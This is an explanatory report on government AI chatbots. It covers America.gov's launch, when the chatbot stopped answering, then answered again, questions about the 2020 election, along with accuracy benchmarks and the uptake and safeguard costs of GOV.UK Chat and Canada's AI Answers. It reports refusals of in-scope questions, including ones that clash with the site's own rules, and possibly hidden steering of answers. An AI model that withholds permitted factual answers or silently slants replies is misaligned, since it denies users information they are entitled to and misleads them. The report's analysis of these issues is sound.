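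People can use the America.gov chatbot without an account. It explains how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote or compare Medicare plans, but it does not give financial, tax or legal advice. As with GOV.UK Chat, that rule is hard to apply neatly. In *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, Scribner (2026) tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The chatbot first replied that it could not give investment advice, then listed common methods, including the government's Trump Accounts for children.

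The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices and technology to other federal agencies, operates America.gov. The National Design Studio built it using Google's Gemini models and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The order that created the studio placed it inside the White House Office (Federal Register, 2025). The site's builders therefore work in the president's own office, and some of the most awkward questions people ask the site are about the president. By contrast, the state pays for Iceland's Evrópuvefur but has no say over its content.

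For now the site only gives information. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, reports that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to connect many of their services to it. The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a section-by-section blog post on the order. According to the site, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027, including Medicare enrollment and passport applications.

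### The first two days

Trump has falsely claimed for years that he won the 2020 election. When the Associated Press (AP) asked about this on launch day, the chatbot answered that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported the AP's tests. The chatbot also answered that the Constitution allows nobody to be elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. Trump said in his launch speech that he was the first president to refuse his salary, but the chatbot named three who had done so before him.

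The chatbot's replies began to change before Trump had finished speaking. When asked again about the 2020 election, it said that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the AP the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. By mid-afternoon, *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) also reported that the chatbot had named Biden as the winner and then stopped answering.

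The next day's results were mixed. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) compared her attempts for the news site Axios with those of colleagues elsewhere in the country. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the news agency AFP repeated a question it had asked on launch day.

| When (US Eastern time) | Who asked | Subject | Response |
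|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | AP | 2020 election fraud, a third term, climate change, presidents' pay | Answered, contradicting Trump |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | AP | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and conviction | Declined |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Axios reporter | Winner in 2020, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, Barack Obama's birthplace | Declined |
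| 30 September | Axios colleague in Arkansas | Winner in 2020 | Answered: Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| 30 September | AFP | 2020 election fraud | Declined, though it had answered the day before |
| 30 September | AFP | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered, contradicting Trump |
| 30 September, about 4:45 p.m. | Axios reporter | Winner in 2020, the Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | Answered |

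On the first afternoon, an unnamed White House official told CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale that the site would keep being updated to provide "the most accurate information from the federal government", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official added that the president and his administration had "been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". The White House later sent Axios a similar statement about updates that did not mention the election.

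### What reporters knew and what they inferred

The chatbot's answers and refusals are well documented, with exact wording and often screenshots, but what caused them is not. Fortune ran the AP's article under a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the article reports only that the site "began modifying its answers" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). AFP wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

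The White House statements do not settle the matter either. Any software team would promise updates after a launch. The remark about the 2020 election is more suggestive, because the White House responded to a question about the chatbot's accuracy by pointing to the president's position, but it did not admit that anyone had changed anything.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. An LLM may judge a borderline question too political on one attempt and acceptable on the next. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user can receive an older reply than another. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the guardrails could also be steering answers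 towards what the president or his party wants.

Chance and stored answers explain the second day fairly well, when people at one news outlet got opposite replies to the same question, but they explain the first day less well. A stored answer only repeats an earlier reply, so it cannot explain the first refusal. The AP also met refusals on several subjects within a single speech, which looks more like a tightened filter or new instructions than chance, but it did not report how many times it asked each question.

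Even if someone did tighten a filter, their motive would still be unknown. An engineer who saw heavy news coverage of the chatbot's election answers might have done it only to keep a passport and benefits service out of a political fight. If there was a change, it did not last, because Lotz was getting the original answers again by the following afternoon.

### Two readings of a refusal

One reading is that a service portal has good reasons to avoid politics. GOV.UK Chat also declines questions outside its scope, and passport clerks don't discuss election results with applicants. An official chatbot's remarks on a politician will be used by one party against another. On launch day, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot of the Biden answer, calling it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". A narrow scope also limits the harm a later government could do,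 since a chatbot that never discusses elections cannot misinform people about them.

The refusals did not match the site's own rules, which weakens this defence. The site excludes "campaign or party information", but the electoral vote count is an official record that the National Archives publishes, and the White House had announced that Americans could ask "any question". The chatbot also answered a political question about inflation under Biden on the same day it refused AFP's question about the election.

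On the second reading, the government was withholding facts that embarrassed the president. The inflation answer is evidence against this reading too, because it contradicted him as plainly as the election answer had. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group that AFP quoted, found that on the first day the chatbot generally gave evidence-based answers even when they contradicted the administration. The record of the first two days fits neither a consistent rule against politics nor a consistent effort to protect Trump.

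Users cannot see the instructions, filters or sources behind an answer, so the worry about silent changes remains regardless of what happened that week. When a reporter asked the chatbot about its guardrails, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions. The GSA did not immediately respond to the same request.

A refusal is also the mildest form steering could take, because it is visible. Someone who asks who won the 2020 election and gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. An answer that leaves out one inconvenient fact looks complete. It could do more harm on a politically disputed question about services, such as which immigrants qualify for a benefit or how to vote by post. If a voter asks about postal ballots and the chatbot describes only voting in person, she might miss her chance to vote even if every statement in the answer is true and has an official link.

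### Telling a scope rule from steering

Three kinds of evidence would help, and outsiders could collect one of them without the government's cooperation.

The first is a published list of what the chatbot will not answer, which names subjects rather than people. Anyone can check a rule like "We do not answer questions about election results", but a general promise of neutrality is much harder to test. The British government also falls short here, because it keeps the full list of GOV.UK Chat's guardrail rules private.

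The second is a dated log of changes to the instructions, filters, sources and models, with a reason for each. New York's technology office published something similar in its compliance report for 2024, which listed the changes it had made to the MyCity chatbot after the press reports. A log entry for 29 September would have shown whether anyone made a change during Trump's speech. It would not have proved the motive, but officials take a greater risk by putting a false reason in a public record than by keeping no record.

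The third is regular testing by outsiders who ask the same questions many times and keep every answer. Suppose a tester asked who won the 2020 election 50 times in each of several batches. If the chatbot refused at random about half the time, most batches would contain between 18 and 32 refusals. A jump from two refusals in one batch to 48 in the next would mean that someone had changed the system, although the change could have been Google or xAI updating a model. The tester would have to vary the wording slightly and leave more than two hours between batches, because otherwise the chatbot might return a single stored answer 50 times.

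Paired questions would test for bias. The AP found that the chatbot declined to discuss Trump's impeachments. Testers could also ask whether the House had impeached Bill Clinton. A refusal would point to a general rule, while an answer would mean the rule protected Trump. The published tests from the first two days do not seem to include such a pair.

None of this would catch a change to the chatbot's sources. Its reply on climate change cited federal climate-science pages. If an agency rewrote those pages, the answer would change even though the chatbot had not. As with Canada's outdated pages, markers who only compared the answer with its source would find nothing wrong. Comparing the pages with archived copies would reveal the change.

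### Accuracy, testing, privacy and use

By early December 2026, neither the White House nor the GSA appeared to have published an accuracy figure for America.gov, a description of how it was tested before launch, or results from any outside evaluation. The executive order promises that the "super intelligence" used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. Another order signed that week tells the government to use this term for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The site advises people to check important information.

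Reporters mostly tested whether the chatbot agreed with Trump, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. Its answer about presidents' salaries, for example, undercut Trump's boast but was partly wrong. Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy did give their pay away, but George Washington, whom the chatbot also listed, offered to serve without a salary and then accepted the US$25,000 a year that Congress gave him. The chatbot's answers about benefits and deadlines, which the service is meant for, have had much less scrutiny. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* found the site useful but questioned whether to trust where it was heading.

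The government promises on the site's privacy page that it does not track users or save conversations, according to Bureaucracy Times. This protects users, but it means specialists cannot grade samples of real conversations the way they did in Britain and Canada. If an answer changes for political reasons, the only record may be someone's screenshot. It is unclear what happens to uploaded PDFs, which may contain names and Social Security numbers.

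The anonymity applies only to asking questions. Under the order, people will use the connected services by signing in through Login.gov, the government's shared login system. The order rules out a central system of records about Americans, but the blog Bureaucracy Times reasonably infers from the text that a single login is different from a single database, and that the order does not address what logs the login will leave. This gap would matter more if the chatbot's answers and a person's applications ever shared one account.

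There are no published figures for how many people use the site. Google's announcement, Kelly (2026), *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, mentions a goal of helping 100 million people reach federal services faster.

The next official document should be a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House body that oversees federal agencies, on how to carry out the order. The office has 90 days to issue it, or until around 28 December if the count began when Trump signed. Scope rules and a change log would be easiest to require when the office writes the memo, before people start applying for Medicare through the same site.

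## Whether government chatbots are more accurate than commercial ones

The US government has published no accuracy score for America.gov, so Americans cannot tell whether it answers questions about Medicare better than ChatGPT does. Britain and Canada have published scores, and the teams behind GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers both claim that their service does better than consumer assistants on questions about government. Canada's auditors got the opposite result when they tested Charlie. No published test seems to have put the same questions to a current government service and current commercial assistants and had the same people mark both sets of answers. The comparison therefore relies on separate tests, most of which are weaker evidence than people have taken them to be.

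### What small samples can show

A service's score on a sample of questions is only an estimate of its score on all the questions it might get. A 95% interval gives the range of true scores that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook formula.

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie, on the auditors' six questions | 2 of 6 (33%) | about 10% to 70% |
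| Public AI tools, on the same six questions | 5 of 6 (83%) | about 44% to 97% |
| Surveyed app users who found GOV.UK Chat useful | 33 of 45 (73%) | about 59% to 84% |
| AI Answers, third trial | 96.7% of 1,155 | about 95.5% to 97.6% |

The first two intervals overlap between 44% and 70%, so Charlie and the public tools could be equally accurate. If they are, splitting the seven correct answers between them at random would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada gave a single score for all the public tools. If several of them each got five answers right, the evidence of a difference is stronger than these figures suggest, but the audit does not make clear whether they did.

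The GOV.UK Chat figure is also a poor guide to accuracy, because it counts users who liked the service, and they could not have known whether its answers were right.

Only AI Answers has a narrow interval, about one point either way. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if every marker had been too generous or all the questions had been easy. For the second trial, the Government of Canada (2025) could report 95% if the answers only had to be free of errors, or 80.5% if the same answers also had to be useful.

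### Different meanings of "accurate"

| Service | Score | What earns it | Who marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | 90% | The answer meets every standard for published GOV.UK content | Specialists and automatic tools, for the team that builds it |
| AI Answers, third trial | 96.7% | The marker finds no error | Experts from the departments, and software for 174 answers |
| New York's MyCity chatbot, 2025 | 95% to 99% | Staff judge the answer correct, after leaving out those with "room for improvement" | The office that ran it |
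| Canada's tax call centres, auditors' own calls | 17% to 56% | The answer is correct, with completeness marked separately | Outside auditors |

GOV.UK Chat gave Which? an answer about rental income that was correct but left out something necessary. Its score would depend on the standard used. It should fail the British standard because of the omission. A Canadian marker looking for errors would probably pass it, though not as fully correct and useful, and the Canadian auditors would have marked it accurate but incomplete.

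Services also differ in which questions they count when measuring accuracy. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get none. An assistant that answered all 100 and got 79 right would help as many people, but it would give 21 wrong or incomplete answers instead of nine, and its accuracy score would be 79% instead of 90%. Whether that makes it worse depends on what the 12 people without an answer from GOV.UK Chat do next.

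### 22,000 questions from GOV.UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, from the Open Data Institute, is the largest public test of commercial models on government questions. The institute's researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, write questions and answers from them for invented people of different ages, incomes and schooling across the UK's four nations. They based the style of the questions on real requests for advice, mostly from Reddit, because model-written questions tend to be tidier than human ones.

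They then tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on 500. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. Marking worked like this:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It checks each claim against the facts in the official answer.
3. The score, from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall, the two measures that GDS also uses for GOV.UK Chat.

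Suppose the official answer contains eight facts, and a model makes ten claims, six of which the official answer supports. Precision is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, and recall is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. This is not the percentage of questions the model got right.

| Model | Average score | Middle score (median) | Spread (standard deviation) | Refusals |
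|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2's typical answer was slightly better than Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but its average was lower because its bad answers were much worse. The researchers call this a long tail. They did not publish the full distribution, but a model that scored 0.95 on 85% of the questions and zero on the rest would have nearly the same figures, with an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.34. A public service might sensibly prefer Haiku because it apparently failed badly less often.

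Users get little warning of bad answers, since every model refused or admitted ignorance less than 2% of the time. The true rate may be even lower, because the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one proper answer in 150. Some of the errors would also be expensive to act on. The Open Data Institute describes Llama 3.1 8B answering that a court order is essential to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which would send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the ordinary Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the return it must file.

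The researchers showed the models three sample answers in the official style, without setting a word limit. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The losses ranged from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, so shorter answers were only slightly less accurate. The models were also answering from memory, whereas AI Answers writes at most four sentences from a page it has just downloaded. The benchmark gives no reason to think that answering this briefly makes AI Answers less accurate.

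The marking may also overrate long answers. Haiku made an average of 16.6 more claims per answer than the official text did. If an official answer has ten facts, Haiku would have made about 27 claims, and the marking model must have accepted about 21 of them to give it a score of 0.87. Ten facts can support 21 claims only if many of the claims repeat or closely restate others. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and found only minor disagreements with the marking model, so this possible bias probably doesn't overturn the results, but it is a reason not to give much weight to small differences.

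The benchmark's biggest limit for this comparison is that it measures models rather than the products people use. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude models, but the government adds its own choice of sources, instructions and checks, and the benchmark has not tested any of those. Most consumer assistants also add to their models, since they can now search the web.

### Newer models with tools

Models that can look things up still struggle with benefits rules. In June 2026 the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a private test of questions about SNAP (the US programme that helps poor households buy food), answered 71.7% correctly. Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model could be trusted to give guidance on the programme. On a revised version of the test, updated on 12 October, Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%.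 Because the test changed, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from better models.

The 77% score and GOV.UK Chat's 90% are not directly comparable, because the American questions cover one complicated programme, while the British score averages over all topics, many of them simple. But Vals AI also found that how models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew. This favours government services in one respect, because they mainly offer a good search of the right pages.

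### Which? tests six consumer assistants

Britain's best-known test of commercial AI tools is Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, from September 2025. Researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six tools, and Which? specialists marked 228 answers. Perplexity scored highest, with 71 out of 100, followed by the AI summaries in Google's search results (70), Gemini (69), Copilot (68), ChatGPT (64) and Meta AI (55).

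These scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which mostly means whether the answer carried proper warnings. A correct answer without a warning loses marks, so a score of 64 doesn't mean that ChatGPT was wrong 36% of the time. Google's summaries appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so their score covers a different and possibly easier set.

The individual errors are more useful because several concern government rules. The researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could lead someone to pay in too much. When asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free official service but also to companies that charge high fees for this.

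GOV.UK Chat could not have made the second mistake, because its sources include no such companies. In the Icelandic experiment with Evrópuvefur, experts likewise objected to far more sources when the service could search the open web. But the restriction also keeps GOV.UK Chat from using the tax authority's detailed manuals or the explanations that charities write for people on low incomes, which a commercial assistant with web search can read. On a question about the tax on a house given to a sister, that might make the commercial assistant more accurate.

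The Which? test is dated because the products have changed several times since. OpenAI told Which? that people should select ChatGPT's built-in search tool for such questions. Which? later tried GOV.UK Chat, but with different questions and without scoring it.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading commercial chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and found that their answers changed over time. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the false claims behind the most politically sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several applied one nation's rules to the whole of the UK, the same kind of mistake that Qwen3-32B made about the Scottish maternity grant. New York's and the World Health Organization's chatbots also changed their answers from one attempt to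 the next, so inconsistency does not favour either government or commercial chatbots.

### When the search engine answers first

Many people who never open a chatbot still get AI answers about government rules, because search engines put AI summaries above their links. The Government Digital Service cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 75% of online adults in the UK read these summaries at least sometimes. The summaries are therefore probably a bigger rival to GOV.UK Chat than ChatGPT is.

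Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example that Giorgio Di Tunno and Neil Starr of Britain's Department for Business and Trade published in April. When someone searches Google for the cost of setting up a charity, the summary gives £40 by post or £13 online. But since 1 February 2026 the fee for registering a company, which is one way to set up a charity, has been £124 by post or £100 online.

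The department responded by removing outdated pages, improving its plans for keeping the rest current, and testing a label that shows when staff last reviewed a page and when they will next review it. These changes may help search engines pick the right figure, and would help any government chatbot that reads the same pages. They do not let the department correct the summary itself, whereas GDS can at least change its own system when an answer is wrong.

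One example cannot show how often summaries fail, and the evidence on whether they are worse than chatbots is mixed. Google's summaries scored one point higher than Gemini in Which?'s test. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), summaries did worse than both chatbots and ordinary search results, although they still contradicted the falsehoods most of the time. Propaganda is a different problem from fees, where the danger is an outdated figure rather than a deliberate falsehood.

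### The builders' own comparisons

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that GOV.UK Chat "scores higher than widely-used consumer AI assistants" on government-related questions. It did not name the assistants or give their scores, the number of questions, the test date or the marking rules. It also said the chatbot's accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks, without naming any. The claim of higher scores may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without these details.

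The Canadian team's figure of 56% for ChatGPT is just as hard to check. Both teams chose questions from their own field and marked their own product. Questions built from Canada.ca pages favour the service that uses only federal websites. But Canadians would also ask it these questions, so the advantage is not entirely unfair.

### What a wrong answer does to the reader

The best evidence on how much a chatbot's accuracy matters to the people who read it comes from a randomised experiment in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions reflected mistakes that officials make, and at least two experts had checked each answer. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, apparently from a chatbot.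 The researchers had picked the suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere between 53% and 100%.

Caseworkers alone got 49% of questions right, where guessing would give 20% to 25%. Chatbot suggestions raised this by 8 points when the chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate, by 24 points when it was 80% to 93% accurate, and by 27 points when it was 96% to 100% accurate. Most of the gain was therefore already present at 80% to 93% accuracy. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65% right, because they often didn't follow them.

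The damage from wrong suggestions is visible in the results for individual questions. The table covers the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need for its correct suggestions to help as much as its wrong ones hurt.

| Questions | Alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
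|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds according to the paper, or by 60% on these figures. As the break-even column shows, a chatbot that is right half the time helps a lot with questions that hardly anyone can answer but does real harm on those most people already know. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy from 75% to about 80% on easy questions and from 22% to about 62% on hard ones, assuming it made mistakes equally often on both.

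Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The direction is less in doubt, because wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions. Multiple-choice questions are also simpler than real work. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers scored 85% on 89 of these questions, but 76% when it had to answer them in its own words. That nine-point gap is a reason to distrust high scores on any multiple-choice test, including *CIVI*'s.

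The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was only 0.04. An agency can therefore learn almost nothing about a chatbot's accuracy from users' trust in it or from satisfaction surveys.

A government service with 95% accuracy would raise the accuracy of caseworkers like these by perhaps three points more than a commercial one with 85%. The difference may be larger for the general public, because someone who doesn't know the rule has no answer of her own to fall back on, and the more she trusts the chatbot, the more her accuracy depends on the chatbot's. In the survey reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 70.8% of people trusted information from LLMs about public services at least somewhat, and 23.5% trusted it very much. The GOV.UK name adds to that trust, so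 people are probably more likely to believe an error there than the same error from ChatGPT.

### The answer on accuracy alone

The evidence does not establish that government chatbots are more accurate than commercial ones. The test of Charlie was too small to prove that commercial chatbots are more accurate, but New York's chatbot gave wrong answers about vouchers and cash, which shows that public ownership alone does not guarantee accuracy.

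Services that make a strong model answer from current official pages, as GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers do, were probably more accurate on ordinary government questions than the consumer assistants of 2025, because they use the right source and exclude the wrong ones. Two teams working separately reported this advantage. It is unclear how much of it remains over the assistants of late 2026, which search much better. There is no good evidence that the government services are more accurate on tax questions that depend on facts people don't mention.

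A fair test would be cheap compared with what governments have spent on these services. It would need:

1. The same questions for every service, taken from what people really ask, vague wording and missing facts included. To tell a 90% service from a 95% one with reasonable confidence takes about 430 questions. Each should go in several times, as free text and not as multiple choice.
2. The same dates. An answer about company fees that was right on 31 January 2026 was wrong the next day.
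3. The same markers, who know the rules and don't know which service wrote which answer. They should mark accuracy, completeness and refusals separately, and check against the law in force as well as the official page, since the page may be out of date.
4. Current models in the form that people use, with search switched on, and with versions recorded so that others can repeat the test.

Governments share very little of their evaluation work. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* points out that US agencies and states evaluate their systems carefully but have no common format, marking scheme or public collection of results, so they can't build on what others have learned. Some materials for a shared evaluation already exist. The Open Data Institute has released its questions and software, and Full Fact has published its 22 questions with model answers. Either could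 include GOV.UK Chat in its next round of tests if GDS gave it access.

The test should also include people, because the experiment in Los Angeles shows that a chatbot's accuracy can differ greatly from that of the people using it. GDS has already had 99 people complete timed tasks with GOV.UK Chat. It could repeat the exercise with half the participants using a consumer assistant, and count how many in each group get the right answer.

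## How many people use these services, and what safeguards cost

Even a very accurate official chatbot helps only the people who use it, and so far few people have used the most carefully tested ones. This is partly because of precautions the builders chose, such as making people sign in, and partly for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a lack of publicity.

### Uptake in Britain and Canada

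GOV.UK Chat is available only in the GOV.UK app, which opened to the public in July 2025. PublicTechnology's *GOV.UK App passes 250,000 downloads* (2025) put sign-ups at about 260,000 in late November, or one in 211 adults. Trendall reported that the app had 563,000 registered users by May 2026, or about one adult in a hundred. GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026) gives the latest figure, over 600,000 downloads by July.

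Most of these people had not tried the chatbot. It had 7,800 users in the seven weeks before its official launch, or 1.4% of those registered by May. They asked about 1.9 questions each, while the 641 people in the app pilot asked 4.2 each in only four weeks. People who volunteer for a test are probably keener than the public, so the pilot was a poor guide to everyday use. GDS does not appear to have published a newer count, beyond saying "thousands" in a July post.

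The first 15,000 questions are also few compared with how often people seek answers elsewhere. HMRC takes about 100,000 calls a day, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports an average of 85 million visits a month to the website. GDS cites an Ofcom finding that 54% of adults use AI tools, which would be about 30 million people in the UK. Worldwide, commercial assistants have more than a billion users.

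The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites unnamed research that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. At about 300 questions a day, it would have reduced HMRC's calls by only 0.3% even if every question had been about tax and had replaced a call. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says it is unclear whether the government means the chatbot to add to the helplines or replace them. England's NHS 111 website mostly added contacts rather than replacing existing ones. Even a fall in calls would not prove that people got the right answer, which is the weakness of containment as a measure.

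During the third trial of AI Answers, the Canada.ca Experience Office measured how many visitors tried the service when they saw a banner for it. The rate was about 1.5% on the Contact page (2.0% for the better of two banner positions), about 0.5% on employment insurance pages, and between 0.03% and 0.04% on health pages.

Usage varies enormously between services. The table converts figures from the earlier cases into monthly averages. These figures count different things, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

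| Service | How people reach it | Approximate use per month |
|---|---|---|
| US Social Security phone lines, October 2025–April 2026 | They phone the agency | 2.7 million calls handled by automation |
| NHS 111 online, April 2024 | They visit a website | 662,000 completed sessions |
| Canada's tax chatbot (beta), April–August 2025 | They visit the tax agency's web pages | 300,000 questions |
| GOV.UK Chat, March–May 2026 | They download an app, sign in and opt in | 9,200 questions |
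| AI Answers, third trial | They click a banner on one of 112 pages | 2,500 questions |
| New York's MyCity chatbot, July–August 2025 | They visit the city's business site | 1,100 questions |

### Publicity and placement

GDS released the chatbot quietly on purpose, so early use was bound to be low. The app had also received little publicity. PublicTechnology reported in November 2025 that a large campaign expected in September had not started, and that the government attributed the app's growth to "organic" causes, which could include word of mouth. More publicity probably would have increased use, as GDS's *Insights from the first five months of the GOV.UK app public beta* (2025) describes a positive response to notifications inside the app and to outside articles about pensions and company registration.

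The Canadian trial is better evidence on placement because the chatbot and its safeguards were the same on every page. Visitors to the Contact page were roughly 40 times as likely to try it as visitors to the health pages. People looking for a phone number have probably failed to find an answer, while people reading about flu may already have one. On the Contact page, 201 of 9,971 visitors clicked a banner fixed to the bottom of the screen, compared with 71 of 8,772 for one at the top. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the team decided to use the bottom position in future.

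Those rates allow a rough estimate of how much use Britain gives up by keeping the chatbot in an app. If 0.03% of the website's monthly visits led to a chat, there would be about 25,000 chats a month, and at 0.5% there would be 425,000. British visitors may behave differently, and the same person can visit many times, but even the lowest rate would produce several times the app's usage.

Low uptake also limits the harm from errors. If GOV.UK Chat handled 425,000 chats a month, with 1.9 questions in each, it would give about 70,000 wrong or incomplete answers a month at its current error rate. Releasing it gradually is therefore a reasonable safeguard while the service is experimental, but it becomes harder to justify the longer people use something worse instead.

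### What each safeguard costs

**Sign-in and opt-in.** To use GOV.UK Chat, people download the app, sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared account, and opt in. The account is probably a small obstacle. LITRG explains that it takes an email address and a password, with no identity check, so people without a passport or driving licence can use the chatbot. By February 2026, 15 million people had also verified their identity with One Login, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). That is 25 times the number of app downloads, so the separate app probably puts off more people than the account does.

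The number of people who give up at the opt-in screen is unknown, but GDS could measure it. PublicTechnology reports that the app's team already runs experiments in which different users see different versions. The team could show half of new users a shorter route into the chatbot, compare how many people drop out of each route, and check whether those who take the shorter one still understand that answers can be wrong.

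**Refusals.** The chatbot leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, even though it now asks people to clarify ambiguous ones. In the second Canadian trial, some users apparently didn't scroll far enough to see that AI Answers had asked them a clarifying question, so the team added a scroll indicator.

Canada's limit of three questions per conversation seems to restrict users less. The first two trials averaged just over 1.4 questions per session, so at most 22% of sessions could have included three questions, and the true share was probably lower.

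GOV.UK Chat summarises the guidance and leaves people to check it and decide what to do. In the website pilot, it was about as quick and easy as the site's search box. The chatbot's main benefit is saving time, but people who already know how to search the site may save none if they open the links and read the pages, as the warnings recommend. Those who do save time have probably skipped this check, so they have no protection from a wrong answer.

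GOV.UK Chat has no access to personal records. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their information, and comments under its launch announcement suggest the same demand. One person gave a passport number and a visa application number, both blanked out on the published page, and asked the team to check why an electronic visa would not link to an account. The chatbot could not have helped, because it can explain the general rules but cannot look up an application. Without access to records, it cannot leak them, and Which? reports that GDS stores conversations separately from people's One Login identities. However, people with a problem in their own case still have to phone.

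The GDS chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS chose accuracy over speed, because the newest models were more capable but slower. To test how the delay affected users, it showed 144 people answers at four speeds and in three response modes. People were more satisfied when answers came faster, but GDS did not publish by how much. The delay matters less to someone who would otherwise wait on hold than to someone comparing the chatbot with a search engine.

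GDS is considering showing users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which its testers liked. A second model now checks the whole answer before the user sees any of it, so with this change the check would come too late to block the first sentence. Checking each sentence separately would be faster, but it could not detect whether the whole answer lacked an essential condition. The pensioner who asked about her winter fuel payment would have seen "No" some seconds before the advice to check her total income.

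### When a stricter service leads to more wrong answers

Suppose 1,000 people each ask GOV.UK Chat one question within its scope. At its current answer rate and accuracy, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 120 get none.

The rest of the example uses invented numbers. Suppose a less strict version also answers the remaining 120 questions but gets only 70% of them right, because they are harder. Its overall accuracy is 87.6%, which looks worse than the strict version's 90%. Now suppose that everyone the strict version turns away asks a commercial assistant that is right 56% of the time. Canada's team gave ChatGPT that score, but on different questions and with a method it did not publish.

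| Out of 1,000 people | Strict service only | Strict service, then a commercial assistant | Less strict service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 | 859 | 876 |
| Wrong or incomplete answer | 88 | 141 | 124 |
| No answer | 120 | 0 | 0 |

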